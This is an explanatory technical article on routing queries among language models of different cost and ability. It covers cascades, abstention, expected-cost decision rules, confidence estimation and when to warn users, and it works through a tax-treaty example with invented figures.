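# Choosing among AI models when none is confident, and what to tell the user

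## Routers, cascades and the case where every model may fail

Model routing means choosing a language model for each query from a pool of models that differ in price and ability. Companies do it mainly to save money, because a small model can answer many everyday questions for a fraction of what the largest one costs. Most work on routing concerns whether to use a cheap model that might be good enough or an expensive one that probably will be. A harder case is a query that no model in the pool is likely to get right.

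Take a pool of three models and a user who asks how two overlapping tax treaties treat a foreign pension. The system has an estimate of each model's chance of answering correctly (the figures are invented):

| Model | Cost of one answer | Estimated chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 cents | 0.20 |
| Medium | 1 cent | 0.35 |
| Large | 10 cents | 0.30 |

The system can return the small model's answer, which will be wrong four times in five. It can pay a hundred times as much for the large model's answer, which will still be wrong seven times in ten. It can return an answer with a warning that it may be wrong (a warned answer), or return no answer from any model (abstention). If it returns an answer without a warning, the user sees a fluent paragraph that looks just like a correct one.

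### Routers and cascades

A router picks a model before any model has answered. This limits the cost to one answer, but the choice has to be based on the query alone. A cascade tries a cheap model first and, if confidence in the answer is low, passes the query to a stronger, usually more expensive model, which is called escalation. The decision to escalate can be based on an actual answer, but every rejected answer adds to the cost.

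*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) describes an early cascade of language models. A small trained model scores each answer from 0 to 1, given the query. If the score is above a threshold, the cascade returns the answer. Otherwise it calls the next model. In one case study, the cascade had to tell from a news headline which way the price of gold was moving. It first called GPT-J, a small and very cheap model, and accepted the answer if it scored above 0.96. If not, it called J1-L, another cheap model, with a threshold of 0.37. Everything else went to GPT-4, whose answer was final. Compared with using GPT-4 alone, costs fell by 80% and accuracy rose by 1.5%. The cheap models could add accuracy because on about 6% of the headlines GPT-4 was wrong and one of them was right.

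A year later, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues trained routers to choose between a strong and a weak model (*RouteLLM*, 2024). Their main data were 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. The router estimates the probability that the strong model's answer would win. The query goes to the strong model if that probability is at least a cost threshold α, and to the weak one otherwise. On public benchmarks, this cut costs by more than half with little loss of quality.

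Both designs handle the treaty question badly because neither has an option for rejecting every model. The *FrugalGPT* cascade passes the question up to GPT-4 and stops there, however poor the answer. In the *RouteLLM* design, the strong model does not win if both models fail, so an accurate router will give the query a low win probability and send it to the weak model.

### Abstention and how to measure it

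The idea of letting a system decline to answer is much older than language models. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) traces it to Chow, who analysed it in 1957 and 1970 for machines that read scanned business documents. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied it in machine learning in 2010. Geifman and El-Yaniv used it in 2017 to lower the error rates of image classifiers, and by 2021 Xin and colleagues were applying it to language models.

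Zellinger and his co-authors joined this line of work to cascades. Each model *i* in their cascade has a confidence score Φᵢ and two thresholds, an upper one φᵢ and a lower one ξᵢ:

- if Φᵢ > φᵢ, the cascade returns the answer;
- if ξᵢ ≤ Φᵢ ≤ φᵢ, it passes the query to the next model;
- if Φᵢ < ξᵢ, it abstains.

The last model has only the lower threshold, since no model follows it. Without the lower thresholds, the system is an ordinary cascade, in which the last model always answers. With a lower threshold of 0.25 on the small model, the system would stop there on the treaty question, at a cost of 0.1 cents, and give up the medium model's 35% chance.

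All of this depends on the confidence score, a number meant to track the chance that a model's answer is right. Calibration is agreement between such scores and actual frequencies. Suppose a model answers 100 queries:

| Confidence score | Answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 36 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 |

These scores are perfectly calibrated, so 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are right, and likewise for the other scores. Coverage is the share of queries that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If the system returns everything, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 36%. If it abstains on the bottom group, coverage falls to 80% and selective risk to 25% (20 wrong out of 80), but it also withholds four right answers. If it keeps only the top group, coverage is 40% and selective risk is 10%. Subtracting 0.1 from every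 score would not change these trade-offs, because the answers would stay in the same order. But the scores would no longer be calibrated, so a threshold of 0.8 would no longer correspond to an 80% chance of being right.

Real figures can look quite favourable to abstention. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on short factual questions. The model was right on 59.0% of them when it answered them all. With a method that adds a round of self-questioning before the answer and outputs "I don't know" when the question fails that check, coverage was 87.7% and selective risk fell from 41.0% to 33.8%. Per hundred questions, wrong answers dropped from 41 to about 30 and right answers only from 59 to 58, though about a third of the answers users received were still wrong.

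### Queries that every model answers, and queries that none does

Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, ran 9,746 test queries through eight models. The queries required tool calls, in which a model asks an outside program to do something, such as place a share order, and has to get the function and its arguments right. All eight models failed on 14.3% of the queries, which the researchers call impossible. All eight succeeded on 26.9%, the trivial queries. On the remaining 58.8%, the decisive queries, some models succeeded and others failed.

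A good choice of model improves accuracy only on decisive queries. On a trivial query the cheapest model is good enough, and on an impossible one, which every model in the pool fails, the choice affects only the cost. Because of the impossible queries, no router using this pool could have answered more than 85.7% of all queries correctly. The best single model answered 75.6% correctly and the Switchcraft router 78.3%, so about two thirds of Switchcraft's failures were on impossible queries.

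These labels rest on one run per model, and a model can fail once through bad luck. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, checked for this with a different pool of nine models. A perfect chooser would have been right on 82.7% of queries when they used single runs and 81.7% when they used the majority result of ten runs. Luck therefore does not explain the roughly 17% or 18% of queries that every model failed.

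A query is "impossible" only for a particular pool of models, and another pool might succeed. Tariq and Guinan (2026), in *Routing Beyond Task Categories*, gave 60 multiple-choice biology questions to four models and found 12 that none of them could answer. With just two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the number of unanswered questions fell to eight. The kind of work matters at least as much. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk*, compared four ways of running the same model, from one direct attempt to a long deliberation among several agents. For 7.3% of 4,181 competition mathematics problems, all four methods failed. Across ten combinations of model and test, that share ranged from 0.8% to 22.7%.

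An impossible query is also different from an unanswerable one. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) separates three grounds for abstaining: the question may have no answer, the model may be unable to answer it, or the model may have ethical or safety reasons not to. A query is impossible when the second ground applies to every model in the pool.

Some questions that every model seems to fail are simply bad questions, and escalating them to another model doesn't help. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test item that asks which biome has cold winters and is known for its pine forests. The small and large models both chose taiga. Both were marked wrong because the answer key says deciduous forests, though most geography teachers would agree with the models. Faulty keys are common enough that Agarwal and colleagues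 had to correct 27% of the entries in one of their datasets.

Router designers have some reason to exclude queries that every model fails, since they don't help identify the better model. *ICL-Router* (2025) describes a set of 500 "challenging" queries, each of which between one and four of eight models answered correctly. However, a test set built the same way would not show what the router does when every model fails.

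### The gap in the usual rule

The most familiar routing rule is to use the cheapest model whose estimated chance of success is at least some threshold τ. With τ = 0.7, no model qualifies for the treaty question. The rule does not cover that case, so someone has to write a default, possibly without giving it much thought.

A router can end up using its default for every question. Tariq and Guinan tested a router with a threshold of 0.90, and no model met it on any of 120 new questions. The router therefore fell back each time on the model with the highest estimated chance of answering correctly. It got 65 questions right at $2.96 per thousand queries. Sending every question to Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model in the pool, would have got 71 right at $0.63 per thousand.

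A router can avoid the empty list by using a relative threshold. *IPR* (2025) sets the threshold for each query at (1 − τ) times the best model's score on that query, where τ is now the user's tolerance for lower quality. The best model always meets this threshold, so the list is never empty. For the treaty question, a tolerance of 0.5 puts the threshold at 0.175, and the small model passes with its score of 0.20. The user then gets an answer that is probably wrong, even though the model that gave it met the threshold.

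### Cheapest, likeliest or most expensive

Where designers do write a default, it usually sends the query to the cheapest model, the likeliest one or the most expensive one.

A routing system sometimes selects the cheapest option only because an error occurred. Yang and colleagues asked language models to act as routers and name the method to use on each problem. When a reply contained no readable label, their software recorded the cheapest method, a single direct attempt. This happened on 14.2% of problems with one router and 25.5% with another, so a good part of those routers' apparent savings came from unreadable output. In the same study, a separate confidence gate instead chooses the more expensive of its two methods when the confidence score is missing.

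There is also a serious argument for going cheap, and it follows from the way researchers usually score routers, by accuracy for a given cost. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, set it out with a standard model from educational testing. If a strong model has ability θ₁, a weak one θ₂, and a query has difficulty *d*, then escalation raises the chance of a right answer by

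σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gain is largest when *d* lies halfway between the two abilities, and it shrinks to nothing as queries get very easy or very hard. With abilities of 2 and 0, escalating a query of difficulty 1 adds 46 percentage points. At difficulty 5 it adds four. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in their data: escalating the second-hardest fifth of queries gave accuracy 6.3 points higher than escalating the hardest fifth. A router that does well on this measure will therefore tend to leave the hardest queries with the cheap model. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends paying for upgrades in order of quality gained per dollar, which leads to the same place.

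Switchcraft first tries to catch impossible queries and return them to the agent that sent them. If a query passes that check but no model clears the threshold, Switchcraft uses the model with the highest estimated chance of success. This default makes the best use of the available models when the estimates are good, but Tariq and Guinan's result of 65 out of 120 shows what can happen when they are poor.

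A cascade naturally defaults to its most expensive model, as in *FrugalGPT*. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) gives a typical version in pseudocode. The small model's answer must pass a validity check and stay within an uncertainty limit, and the model can retry several times. If it keeps failing, the large model answers, and the code returns that answer unchecked. This default assumes that more expensive models are more capable, which is only sometimes true. On Tariq and Guinan's first 120 questions, Sonnet 5.5 cost about ten times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna but got fewer right, 76 against 82. On their next 144 questions, Sonnet got 99 right and Luna got 86.

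For the treaty question, the cheapest default model costs 0.1 cents and has a 20% chance of being right, while the model most likely to be right costs 1 cent and has a 35% chance. A cascade that reaches the large model costs 11.1 cents for all three attempts, and its final answer has a 30% chance of being right. Whichever default the designer picks, the user will probably get a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues describe this as a choice between misleading the user cheaply and wasting money, and conclude that when no model is confident, the system should openly tell the user.

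### Two different things to tell the user

A user might want to know that an answer is doubtful, or that it came from a different model than expected. People easily confuse the two, partly because engineers use "fallback" both for the default when no model qualifies and for replacing one model with another.

Silent fallback means serving a query with a different, usually weaker, model without telling the user. Whether this happens is separate from whether the answer is right. Suppose the user selects the large model and it answers the treaty question. The system hasn't switched models, but the answer is still wrong seven times in ten. Now suppose the large model is overloaded, and the system sends a request for 15% of 80 to the small one without telling the user. The answer is almost certainly right, but it didn't come from the model the user chose.

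The two messages also rest on different evidence. The system can identify with certainty which model it called, so a notice about a switch can be accurate. A warning about doubt depends on an estimate, and if the score is badly calibrated, the system will put warnings on good answers and leave them off bad ones. Tariq and Guinan's router flags in its log every query for which no model cleared the threshold. A product that kept the same flag would have grounds for a warning, but to report a switch it would also need to log the model's name.

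## Putting a price on answering, escalating, warning and declining

Whether a system should return an answer that is probably wrong depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A bad guess at a quiz question does almost none, while a bad answer about a foreign pension could lead to a tax penalty. If a designer assigns dollar costs to errors and to declining, the system can add in the price of each model and compare all its options on one scale.

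### The expected-cost rule

Let *p* be the chance that a model's answer is right, *c* the price of running the model, and *E* the cost of an error. On average, returning that model's answer costs

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *E*.

The penalty for abstaining, *A*, covers whatever the user has to do instead. The system calculates the total penalty for each model and chooses the model with the lowest, unless *A* is lower, in which case it abstains.

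Suppose the three models have the same prices as before ($0.001, $0.01 and $0.10), but their chances of being right are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, so this time the more expensive models are more likely to be right. Abstaining costs $2. All these figures are invented.

| Option | Total if an error costs $0.10 | Total if an error costs $1 | Total if an error costs $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | **$0.071** | $0.701 | $3.501 |
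| Medium model | $0.075 | **$0.660** | $3.260 |
| Large model | $0.160 | $0.700 | $3.100 |
| Abstain | $2.000 | $2.000 | **$2.000** |

Each model is equally unreliable in every column, but the best choice changes from the small model to the medium one and then to giving no answer.

A more expensive model is worth using when *E* is greater than the difference in price divided by the difference in *p*. Moving from small to medium costs $0.009 more and raises *p* by five percentage points, so it is worthwhile when an error costs more than 18 cents. Moving from medium to large is worthwhile when an error costs more than $1.80, and above about $3.17, abstaining is better than using any of the models. The small model is therefore the right default when errors cost less than 18 cents, even though it is wrong seven times in ten.

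On queries that some models can answer, an expensive model becomes worth its price at a much lower cost per error. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, compared models on hard mathematics problems. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were worth their higher price once an error cost somewhere between 1 and 20 cents (the paper gives both figures). They recommend that businesses automating serious work usually buy the most powerful model available. That advice depends on a large gap in accuracy. If the large model in the example were 50 points more accurate than the medium one instead of five, it would pay for itself once an error cost 18 cents instead of $1.80.

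The comparison is the same in a cascade, except that the earlier answers are already paid for, so only the next model's price matters. Escalating from medium to large costs the full $0.10, and beats returning the medium model's answer only if an error costs more than $2. If the earlier answers leave the estimates of *p* unchanged and an error costs $5, the cascade should abstain early instead of paying for all three models first.

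Ranking systems by right answers per dollar, rather than by net value, can favor the less valuable system, as *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) shows. One system completes 20% of requests correctly at 1 cent per request, and another completes 90% at 10 cents. The first gets 20 right answers per dollar and the second only nine. But if a right answer is worth $1, the first produces a net value of 19 cents per request and the second 80 cents.

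### Chow's rule and the cascade loss

With one model and a negligible price, the expected-cost rule becomes Chow's rule, from the 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. The system answers only if

*p* > 1 − *A*/*E*.

If declining costs $2 (*A*) and a wrong answer costs $5 (*E*), the large model needs a 60% chance of being right to justify answering. Including the price of calling it raises the threshold to 62%, so its 40% chance is too low. If *E* is only $1, declining costs more than a wrong answer, so the threshold is negative and the system should always answer.

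*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule doesn't need an exact probability. If the threshold is 0.8, the decision is the same whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96. Choosing between several models requires more accurate probabilities. When an error costs $3, the large model's expected cost is $1.90 and the medium model's is $1.96. But if the large model's true chance of being correct is 0.36 instead of 0.40, its expected cost rises to $2.02, which is more than the cost of using the medium model or abstaining.

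The rule is also optimal only if the scores are true probabilities. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) advise against applying the rule directly to scores estimated from data, and prefer a threshold based on the system's observed error rates.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply the same rule to exam scoring in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. At a threshold of 0.6, the penalty is 1.5 points. The dollar example has the same ratio because, compared with abstaining, a right answer saves $2 and a wrong one costs an extra $3.

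For a whole cascade, Zellinger and colleagues minimise what they call the cascade loss:

P(error and no abstention) + λ_c × E[cost] + λ_a × P(abstention).

Here E[cost] is the average price of running the models, and λ_c and λ_a weight price and abstention relative to errors. This is the expected-cost rule averaged over all queries and divided by the cost of an error. With errors at $5 and abstentions at $2, λ_c is 0.2 per dollar and λ_a is 0.4. For queries like the one in the example, always using the large model gives a loss of 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.62, and always abstaining gives 0.40. Multiplying by $5 gives the earlier totals of $3.10 and $2. Each pair of weights needs its own set of cascade thresholds.

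*Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) splits a weak model's expected loss into a reducible part, which a stronger model would remove, and an irreducible part. This helps with queries that every model may fail, because escalation is worth its price only if the reducible part is large enough. In the $5 case, the router should decline, because abstaining costs $2 and the large model would still leave $3 of expected error cost. A router that considered only the improvement from medium to large would escalate, since that step removes $0.25 of expected error cost for an extra $0.09.

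The router can adapt to new costs without retraining. However, it works only for classification, needs calibration data with labels from several people for each example, and assumes that the stronger model is never worse than the weaker one.

### Adding a warning

A warned answer costs the user time, because the warning is useful only if the user checks. Let *k* be the cost of checking and *r* the share of errors that the user catches. The total is then

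*c* + *k* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) × *E*.

Suppose an error costs $5, checking costs $0.20 and users catch half the errors. The large model's total cost falls from $3.10 to $1.80, which is less than the cost of abstaining. If users catch only 30% of errors, the total is $2.40 and abstaining is cheaper. The two options cost the same when users catch about 43% of errors.

Warnings can also help when errors cost less. At $1 per error, a warning that catches half of them cuts the medium model's total cost from $0.66 to about $0.54. At 10 cents per error, a warning raises the total cost, because the user spends 20 cents of effort to avoid a loss of a few cents. For such queries, the small model's answer without a warning is the best option.

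A warning may also lead users to reject a right answer, and they then have to find it elsewhere, just as if the system had abstained. If users reject a share *f* of right answers, the total cost rises by *p* × *f* × *A*. With the large model and a 50% catch rate, rejecting a tenth of right answers raises the total from $1.80 to $1.88. Rejecting a quarter raises it to $2, the same as abstaining.

The other cost comes from caught errors, which the formula counts as free. That is reasonable if checking also turns up the right answer, as when a user opens the tax treaty and reads the relevant article. But a user who learns only that the answer is wrong still has to spend the $2. With a 50% catch rate, this adds 0.6 × 0.5 × $2 = $0.60 and brings the total to $2.40, even if users never reject a right answer. Users would have to catch about 72% of errors for the warned answer to cost the same as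 abstaining. Warning users and pointing them to a source is therefore worth much more than only warning them that the answer may be wrong.

### Estimating the costs

The price of each model is on the provider's price list. The other figures need some work.

Zellinger and Thomson define the cost of an error as the amount an organisation would pay to avoid one. They suggest more than $100 for medical note-taking in a hospital and perhaps $1 for a search on a shopping site. For medical diagnosis they work through an estimate from American malpractice data:

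- an average payout of about $500,000 per lawsuit;
- one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, two thirds of them over a genuine error;
- one error per 100 diagnoses.

About one error in 1,500 then leads to a lawsuit, which gives $333 per error (elsewhere they round the estimate to about $1,000). This is a useful template, but it includes only what errors cost the defendant, so the other 1,499 errors are priced at zero however badly they harm the patient. Abbas and colleagues argue that the figure should include the damage to everyone affected, since a system can otherwise look efficient because the people it harms are cheap to compensate.

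The cost of abstaining depends on what the user does next. If they spend five minutes searching and their time is worth $24 an hour, abstaining costs $2. If the system hands the query to a support desk, the cost also includes the desk's time. Leaving out the user's time makes abstaining look almost free. If *A* were set at 5 cents, the rule would decline the query even when an error costs only 10 cents.

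Waiting also has a cost, which can exceed the cost of running the model. If the large model takes 30 seconds longer than the others and the user's time is worth $1 a minute, the delay adds $0.50, five times the cost of the answer. If each error costs $5, the large model's total rises to $3.60, and the medium model becomes the best of the three.

Rough cost estimates are often enough to choose an option. Zellinger and Thomson recommend working out the best option for a range of costs, because the same option is often best across much of the range. In the example without warnings, a designer who knows only that an error costs between $5 and $500 can choose to abstain. If the estimate is between $1 and $4, the designer needs a more precise figure, because the medium model, the large model and abstention are each best for part of that range.

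### When users have different stakes

Suppose half the people asking the same question are curious and would lose $1 from an error, while the other half will act on the answer and would lose $5. A designer who uses the average loss, $3, calculates an expected cost of $1.90 for the large model and sends everyone its answer. For the curious users, the expected cost is then $0.70, compared with $0.66 for the medium model. For the users who act on the answer, it is $3.10, compared with $2 for abstaining. Treating the groups separately would lower the average expected cost from $1.90 to $1.33, and nearly all of the saving would go to the users who act on the answer.

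*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of declining varies by input, though Hendrickx and colleagues note that most research assumes a constant cost. In practice, the stakes are hard to find out. A product can ask the user, offer a setting, or infer the stakes from the task, for instance by treating a request to file a form differently from a request to explain it.

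Most of the evidence is discouraging about putting the stakes in the prompt and letting the model decide whether to answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a wrong answer would carry a penalty of anything from 0.1 to 100 points, and the models hardly changed how often they abstained. The researchers then made the decision for each model by comparing its stated confidence with the threshold that matched the penalty. This improved every model's score on very hard questions with high penalties, and GPT-5-mini's average rose from −0.54 to −0.09. Even so, the correct rule applied to overconfident estimates left all ten models below zero, the score for never answering.

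*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found something similar in small open models. Telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point, so the jump to 91% doesn't show that the models were weighing the stakes.

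Training can help a model respond to the accuracy a user requests. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced an earlier failure to a step that rescales rewards within each group of sampled answers. When a group contains only right and wrong answers, the rescaling cancels the size of the penalty, so the model gets the same training signal whether the penalty for an error is small or large. They removed that step and limited the largest penalties. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, their model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. For now, it is safer to keep the penalties in the system's own code, where a higher penalty for errors always raises the confidence threshold for answering.

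### Actions that cannot be undone

When a model acts as an agent, the cost of an error depends on whether someone can reverse it. Suppose an agent has to book a hotel room and declining costs $2. If the user can cancel for free, a wrong booking might cost $1 in wasted time, and the rule lets the medium model book. If the room costs $300 and is non-refundable, the large model needs a 99.4% chance of being right before it can book.

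A warning after the booking only adds the work of checking, since the user can no longer catch the error in time. Asking for approval before the booking lets the user catch it, but with a model that is right 40% of the time, the user would have to catch about 99% of its errors for this to be better than declining.

Some harms, such as a severe clinical error or a leak of sensitive personal data, can't be given a defensible value. Abbas and colleagues leave these out of the sum and set a maximum probability for each, which applies regardless of any savings elsewhere. If the limit is one such failure per thousand requests, acting on one query with a 60% chance of causing one would use up the allowance for 600 requests. They also recommend separating what the model writes from what it has permission to do. A support assistant can then freely draft the explanation of a refund, while a separate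 check controls whether the money is issued.

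## Measuring how confident each model is

The expected-cost rule depends on *p*, the chance that a particular answer is right. A system can't observe *p*, so it has to estimate it from some signal that is available before anyone checks the answer. Six signals are common:

| Signal | What the system needs | Extra cost per query |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of each word the model wrote | None |
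| Stated confidence | Only the model's text | A few more words of output |
| Probability of "yes, this is correct" | Token probabilities | One short extra call |
| Agreement among repeated samples | Only the model's text | Several full answers, plus the work of comparing them |
| Trained confidence tokens | The model's weights, and questions with known answers | One token, once the training is done |
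| Query-only classifier | A record of the model's past right and wrong answers | One call to a very small model |

Errors that a model makes consistently are the hardest to detect. Suppose the small model learned the pension tax rate from an old version of the treaty. The rate is now 10%, but the model answers 15% every time. Token probabilities, the model's own statements and agreement among samples all reflect how strongly the model favors an answer, so all three would indicate high confidence. Trained confidence tokens and query-only classifiers learn from the model's past mistakes, so they have some chance of catching this one.

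### Token probabilities

A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For an answer of *T* tokens, the usual score is the average log-probability:

(1/*T*) × Σ log P(token *t* | the query and all earlier tokens).

Taking the exponential turns this back into a number between 0 and 1. The score is free, but some providers don't return token probabilities.

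Averaging can hide doubt in a long answer. Suppose 19 of an answer's 20 tokens are routine wording with a probability of 0.99 each, and the only token that matters, the tax rate, has a probability of 0.3. The score is still 0.93. Scoring only the final answer, such as the chosen letter in a multiple-choice test, avoids the problem.

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested this score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a small model with 1 billion parameters and a large one with 12 billion. It rated each signal by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer shows more doubt than a randomly chosen right one. Token probabilities got 0.65, on a scale where a useless signal gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

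On a set of artificial arithmetic problems they scored only 0.43, so wrong answers looked slightly more certain than right ones. The researchers suspect that averaging caused this, because harder problems lead to longer working, which contains many predictable connecting words that raise the average.

### Asking the model about its own answer

The system can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model, including one available only through a provider's interface. However, *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (Chuang, Sarma et al., 2025) found that the stated numbers can cluster around a few values. If a model writes 0.95 next to almost every answer, moving the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 has almost no effect.

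A second method gives a finer scale. The system shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no". The score is

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

With probabilities of 0.54 and 0.18, the score is 0.75. The weakness of this method is that the model evaluates its own answer. If it learned the wrong tax rate, it will probably rate that answer as correct.

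### Semantic entropy

If a model is unsure, it will often give different answers when asked the same question several times. Semantic entropy measures how much those answers differ in meaning. The system draws *k* answers, with some randomness in the choice of words, and a second model groups them. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. If the groups contain shares *p*₁, …, *p*ₘ of the answers, the entropy is

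*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ.

Dividing by log *k* puts the result between 0 (every answer means the same) and 1 (all of them differ).

Suppose five samples for the treaty question are "15%", "fifteen percent", "the rate is 15%", "10%" and "exempt". The first three form one group, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, *H* is 0.95, and dividing by log 5 gives 0.59. If four samples had agreed, the result would have been 0.31.

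This simple version counts the answers in each group. The original method also weights each answer by the model's probability for it. Pishehvar and colleagues used the simple version and got an AUROC of 0.87 on GSM8K, far better than they got with token probabilities.

The grouping can go wrong on long answers. When the researchers asked for the capital of Australia, several samples correctly named Canberra but added different invented details. The second model put them in separate groups, so the entropy was near its maximum. Extracting the short final answer before grouping fixed this.

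Semantic entropy cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently. If all five samples give the old rate of 15%, the entropy is zero, just as it would be if all five were right. Token probabilities could in principle catch some of these errors, since a model can repeat an answer while giving its words a low probability. But on GSM8K with ten samples, combining the two signals lowered the AUROC for detecting the small model's errors from 0.87 to 0.85.

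### When sampling costs more than it saves

The system has to pay for all *k* samples before it can decide whether to escalate, even on easy queries. Let one call to the large model cost as much as γ calls to the small one, and let *r* be the share of queries that the system escalates. The average cost per query, in small-model calls, is

*k* + *r*γ.

Always calling the large model costs γ. Routing is therefore cheaper only if

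γ > *k* / (1 − *r*).

In the main GSM8K test, the large model was about 12 times the size of the small one, and Pishehvar and colleagues used that ratio as an estimate of γ. With ten samples and 56% of queries escalated, routing cost 16.7 units per query, compared with 12 for always using the large model. Routing would have broken even if the large model had cost about 23 times as much as the small one.

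The router got 52.8% of the problems right, compared with 48.4% for the large model alone, because the small model was sometimes right where the large one was wrong. If a small-model call costs 0.1 cents, the router costs 0.47 cents more per query than the large model alone, which is worthwhile if an error costs more than about 11 cents.

Five samples gave most of the benefit at lower cost. In a further run, they detected errors as well as ten did, with an AUROC of 0.865 against 0.862. Three samples were noticeably worse, at 0.79. Routing on entropy alone cost 11.6 units and answered 52.0% of queries correctly. Adding token probabilities let the system escalate only 40% of queries, which reduced the cost to 9.8 units and accuracy to 50.8%.

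Sampling also improves the small model's answers, because the system returns the most common one. The small model's accuracy rose from 31% with three samples to 36% with five and 39% with ten, so the extra computation isn't only for measuring confidence.

In the treaty example, whether routing saves money depends heavily on the price gap between the two models. The medium model costs ten times as much as the small one, so drawing ten small-model samples to decide whether to use it can never save money. Drawing five saves money if the system escalates fewer than half its queries. The large model costs a hundred times as much as the small one, so even drawing ten samples saves money if the system escalates fewer than 90% of its queries. These calculations leave out the cost of grouping the answers. They also assume that the small model's uncertainty predicts when the large model will help,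 which is only partly true.

### Trained confidence tokens

Chuang and colleagues trained models to label their own answers, using a method they call Self-REF. It has three steps:

1. The model answers a set of training questions. The system adds a "confident" token after each right answer and an "unconfident" token after each wrong one.
2. The researchers fine-tune the model on these labeled answers. The training skips the text of the wrong answers, so the model learns to mark them without learning to produce them.
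3. On a new query, the model writes its answer and then a confidence token. The score is the probability of the "confident" token divided by the combined probability of both tokens.

The table compares five signals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The small model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and the large one was Llama 3 with 70 billion. Calibration error here is the average gap between the scores and the actual share of right answers. The last column gives the smallest share of queries that the system had to escalate to the large model to match its accuracy.

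| Signal | Calibration error | Queries escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.217 | 100% |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.466 | 100% |
| Token probabilities | 0.347 | 100% |
| Token probabilities after ordinary fine-tuning | 0.081 | 90% |
| Self-REF | 0.040 | 39% |

With Self-REF, the system matched the large model while the small model handled 61% of the queries, which roughly halved the average time per token. Fine-tuning also teaches the small model more about the test's subject, but ordinary fine-tuning reduced the share of queries sent to the large model only to 90%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the confidence tokens.

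Self-REF was also fairly good at identifying questions where no available option was right. Chuang and colleagues removed the correct choice from half the questions in two tests. Although they hadn't trained the models for this, Self-REF identified those questions better than the other signals did.

The confidence token's training labels depend on whether an answer was right, not on whether the model repeats it. If the training set contains enough treaty questions on which the model gave an outdated rate, the model can learn to mark such answers as unconfident; otherwise it has little to learn from. Confident errors still occurred in technical subjects. Asked for the minimum number of clock cycles for a computation, the small model confidently answered 7. The large model gave the right answer, 6, when tested, but a system that trusted the confidence token would never have called the large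 model.

Performance also falls on new kinds of questions. When the researchers trained Llama on a science test and then used it on MMLU, the system had to escalate 70% of queries instead of about 40%. This halves the share of queries that the small model can handle, though the researchers describe the loss as slight.

### Classifiers that read only the query

A classifier can estimate a model's chance of success from the query alone, much as the *RouteLLM* routers do. Training the classifier requires a record of how each model did on past queries but no access to the models' internals, so this method suits a pool of models from different providers.

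Pishehvar and colleagues tested a simple version. They stored 150 GSM8K problems with the results of both models. For each new problem, the system found the most similar stored problems and took a weighted vote of their results. This replaced all the sampling with one lookup that took little compute, but it was much worse at predicting the small model's errors, with an AUROC of 0.61 against 0.87 for semantic entropy.

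The classifier doesn't have access to the small model's answer. If the model gets two in ten treaty questions right, a good classifier will give each of the ten a score of about 0.2. That score is low enough to avoid trusting the model's consistent errors about tax rates. But if all ten questions look alike, the classifier may have no way to tell which two the model answered correctly.

Lookup systems can also fail without any obvious sign. In two runs, the researchers stored the problems using one model's numerical representation of text and searched them using another's. Similarities dropped to almost zero, and in the worse run the predictions were less accurate than chance. The researchers then added a warning for unusually low similarity, which can also flag queries unlike anything in the record.

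### Putting different models' scores on one scale

A score of 0.8 can mean different things for different models. Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999 for an earlier kind of classifier, converts each model's raw score *s* into a probability:

P(right | *s*) = σ(*as* + *b*).

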